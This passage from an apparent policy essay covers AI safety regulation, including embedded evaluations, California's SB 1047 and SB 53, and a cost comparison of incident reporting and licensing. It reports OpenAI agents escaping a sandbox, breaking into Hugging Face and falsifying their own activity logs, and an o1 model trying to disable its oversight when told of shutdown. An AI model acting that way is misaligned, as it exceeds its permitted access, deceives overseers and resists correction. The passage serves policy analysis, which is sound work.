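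Hobbhahn asked Congress to require embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers have an employee's level of access throughout a model's development. Two weeks later Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements with four organisations, including METR and Hobbhahn's own Apollo Research. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

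METR published its first results from deeper access to Anthropic on 5 November. The table compares that work with its October review.

| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other company data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact anything | To redact any non-public information |
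| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. The threshold concerns an early stage of the process that Kokotajlo gave an even chance of being complete by the end of 2028.

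Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and could disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and publishing the information might also speed up the race that worries METR. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

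Anthropic's reason for keeping the material from competitors does not justify keeping it from Congress. A committee could ask METR and Anthropic to present the redacted evidence in a closed session, where its own technical advisers could question them about the other interpretations.

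## California's laws and the dispute over how much evidence is enough

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California had a law, SB 53, that required AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. State officials said the break-in did not count as one. SB 53 was the legislature's second attempt to regulate the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, after opponents complained that nobody had observed the harms it was meant to prevent. SB 53 requires less of companies and is intended to produce the evidence that legislators lacked in 2024, but so far it has produced little that the public can see.

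### SB 1047 and the charge of speculation

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI system committed with little supervision. It did not say how many deaths amounted to mass casualties. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

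Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Casper and colleagues quote the letter as saying there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of this kind from advanced models. That was a fair description of the evidence in August 2024. Trials by RAND and OpenAI had found that AI models did not significantly help people plan a biological attack. But those trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the bill was mainly about models that did not exist yet.

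Wiener now says "we were right, and the critics were wrong". The break-in supports him on one point, because it showed that AI agents can escape their developer's control and attack another company. But it killed nobody, and no public account puts the damage near $500 million, so it does not show that such an escape could cause a catastrophe. Two of the letter's signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

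Wiener also believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill probably would have required a report, since its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that it did.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a law "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

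Size is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. How much this crudeness matters depends on what the law requires. Covering the wrong models has serious consequences if a bill forbids companies to release them, but Casper and colleagues argue that it only creates some unnecessary paperwork if the bill just requires companies to file documents. Newsom seems to have accepted something like this distinction, because the law he signed a year later also covers only very large models.

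### The evidence dilemma and the California report

After the veto, Newsom faced what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence. The dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

Newsom asked three academics to propose a better approach, and their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that legislators draw on evidence beyond observed harm and pass rules that generate more evidence.

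The additional evidence would include modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison. The report points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. Its strongest example is ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The equivalent evidence for AI included a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe that it would be shut down, tried to disable its oversight mechanism 5% of the time.

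Climate models are stronger evidence than the o1 result because they rest on well-tested physics and predict temperatures that anyone can later check. The o1 result shows what a model did in an artificial situation but doesn't measure how often it would do the same in ordinary use. Still, it showed that the concern about control had some basis, and the break-in at Hugging Face confirmed this a year after the report appeared.

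One of the report's historical cases is a program that a student, Robert Morris, released in 1988 to count the computers on the internet. It got out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, because engineers had designed the network for a small community whose members trusted one another. The report concludes that early choices are hard to reverse. Its other cases are tobacco, energy, pesticides, building codes and seat belts. In all six, regulation either worked or came too late. None involves a rule that proved excessive, such as the red-flag law for cars that the House of Lords committee recalled, so the cases cannot show how often early action is a mistake.

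The case for rules that generate evidence depends less on history. In a 2024 index, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues recommended required disclosures, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. They expected incident reporting to cost companies little, since companies would have to report only when something went wrong. But they warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They advised starting with a narrow list of reportable events and widening it with experience.

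### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties, with no number given, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
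| Risk assessment | Required, with no release if the risk was unreasonable | Required, with a published summary |
| Safety plan | Required | Developers must publish their own plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

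In mid-2025, the draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. It also required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and dropped the audits. Fifty-one deaths would rank only as "moderate" on the scale the Lords used, but SB 53 also counts serious injuries, and it needs a lower threshold to catch danger early.

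The statute requires both that the harm reach the numerical threshold and that it come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the numbers and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were sufficient.

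SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Advice that a search engine would supply therefore does not count, but a developer cannot use a rival's chatbot as the baseline. Reflection did this when it compared its Beam model with Kimi K3.

The whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments.

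### What the law has revealed so far

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most reportable incidents under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

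That exception might have applied, because OpenAI's agents hid their cheating and, according to Mission Local, falsified parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The state would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and the statute sets no standard for judging that.

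A law that requires reports mostly after injuries is poorly suited to rare disasters. If one escape in 100 killed somebody, a rule that counted only deaths would miss the other 99 warnings. Aviation regulators collect confidential reports of near misses for this reason. Bommasani and colleagues wanted officials to widen the list of reportable events as reports came in, but a list this narrow may bring in too few reports to learn from. Newsom's office replied to criticism by saying SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the annual review the law requires covers which models and companies it applies to, not which incidents companies must report.

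The public record does not show how many incident reports companies have filed or what the reports contain. Companies submit them confidentially to Cal OES, the state emergency office, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The office must produce anonymised annual summaries from 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". An empty first summary could mean that no incidents happened, that the incidents fell outside the definition or that companies did not report them.

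The published safety plans have been more useful, because outsiders can compare them with what a company does. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the group also alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither allegation establishes a violation, but without SB 53 a broken promise of this kind would not have breached state AI law.

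This arrangement also encourages companies to promise less, since they then have fewer commitments to violate. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

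### Who should have to produce the evidence

Researchers were arguing about the standard of proof before SB 53 existed. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". This is a sensible rule for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse, but the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe may not meet that standard until the catastrophe happens. The best reply is that researchers can test parts of the danger separately, as they did in the laboratory trial with novices, and that the standard applies only to expensive policies.

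That December, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for a stricter condition. He said governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with existing computer systems. He was right that evidence of a danger proves little without a baseline, and Bommasani and colleagues also made marginal risk central to their advice. But marginal risk changes with every model, and developers release models faster than researchers can run trials like the one with novices, so a government that waited to understand it might always be waiting for a study of the latest system.

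Casado could answer that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, because laws on hacking, fraud and negligence already apply to it. Morris's prosecution supports this, since a court could punish him under existing law. The case also shows the argument's limit, because convicting him did nothing to repair the internet's design.

Casper and colleagues object that companies hold much of the evidence their critics are told to produce. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a full account of the cause. The investigation of OpenAI's agents raised the same difficulty, because OpenAI gave the outside researchers access to 18 days of activity and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. If legislators demand proof of a problem before they require disclosure, a company can block the requirement by keeping its evidence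 private.

Casper and colleagues separate rules about how companies work, such as documentation and incident reporting, from rules about what they may build or release. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone the second kind, but consider it a reason to adopt the first. They therefore disagree with Bommasani less than the two papers' titles suggest. In his 2024 article, he also called for incident reporting, though he did not say what regulators should do, and the California report he helped write recommends several of the measures on Casper and colleagues' list.

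Some of the paper's other arguments are weaker. It compares the 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco. The two sound alike, but by 1954 researchers had already found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, so tobacco companies were disputing measured harm. Nobody had measured the harm that the members of Congress were discussing. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not list. These ties are relevant when weighing the article's judgements, but they do not make its argument wrong.

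The best objection to Casper and colleagues is that a disclosure rule may not reveal anything important. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly risk summaries, which SB 53 requires by default even when nothing has changed, could become a formality that buries useful information. SB 53 also missed the best-known AI incident of its first year. This is an argument for better defining what companies must report, not for having no rule.

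### Reporting and licensing compared

An invented example shows when it makes sense to start with reporting. Suppose legislators do not know whether a danger is real. If it is, there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Requiring companies to report incidents would prevent 2% of that loss by helping them correct mistakes. Requiring them to get a license before releasing a model would prevent 40% of it but delay useful products.

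| | Incident reporting | Licensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost a year if the danger is unreal | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Loss prevented a year if the danger is real | $200 million | $4 billion |
| Worth its cost if the chance that the danger is real is above | 10% | 50% |
| Reversibility | Easy to repeal, though nobody can take back a leaked secret | Legislators can repeal it but cannot recover the lost years |
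| Information gained | What went wrong in practice, if the definition covers it | Test results for every model, but little about how blocked models would have behaved |

If legislators put the chance that the danger is real at 40%, licensing would lose an average of $400 million a year (0.4 × $4 billion − $2 billion), while reporting would gain $60 million (0.4 × $200 million − $20 million). Reporting's main value, though, is that it can guide later legislation. If a year of reports always revealed whether the danger was real, legislators could introduce licensing only when it was needed, which would gain an average of $800 million a year from then on (0.4 × $2 billion).

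If the reports revealed a real danger only half the time, the figure would fall to $400 million. A year with no reported incidents would then lower the chance that the danger was real from 40% to 25%. If the definition were so narrow that no relevant incident qualified, the reports would not help legislators decide, and legislators who were reassured by the lack of reports would be worse off than before.

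Delay also carries risk. If the danger is real, a year without licensing raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.4 percentage points. Legislators who think the danger is probably real, or who fear a loss that no later law could repair, have good reason to start with licensing. Those who are less sure can begin with reporting, provided they decide beforehand which findings would lead them to go further, a step missing from SB 53.

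### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because companies design and disclose their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. Its co-authors include Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on the California report, so they are partly assessing their own idea. The paper acknowledges that California needs better outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

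New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The New York legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The amended act will require large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

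Illinois goes further than California on verification with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could find incidents the company had missed or failed to report, which addresses the main objection to SB 53. The audits will begin two years later than SB 1047's would have. A former OpenAI employee similarly told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by an estimated two years or so.

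OpenAI has changed its position too. In August 2025 it wrote to California that this kind of regulation would have held back the aerospace industry during the Space Race (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, after the break-in, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development, according to Syzov (2026, in Ukrainian). The monitoring requirement would cover the stage at which OpenAI's own agents escaped. As with the rules Amodei proposed in 2023, the cost of complying would weigh more on smaller rivals.

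*California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that California legislators questioned AI executives at an October hearing and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. In December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI already give METR and other evaluators this kind of access, but only voluntarily.
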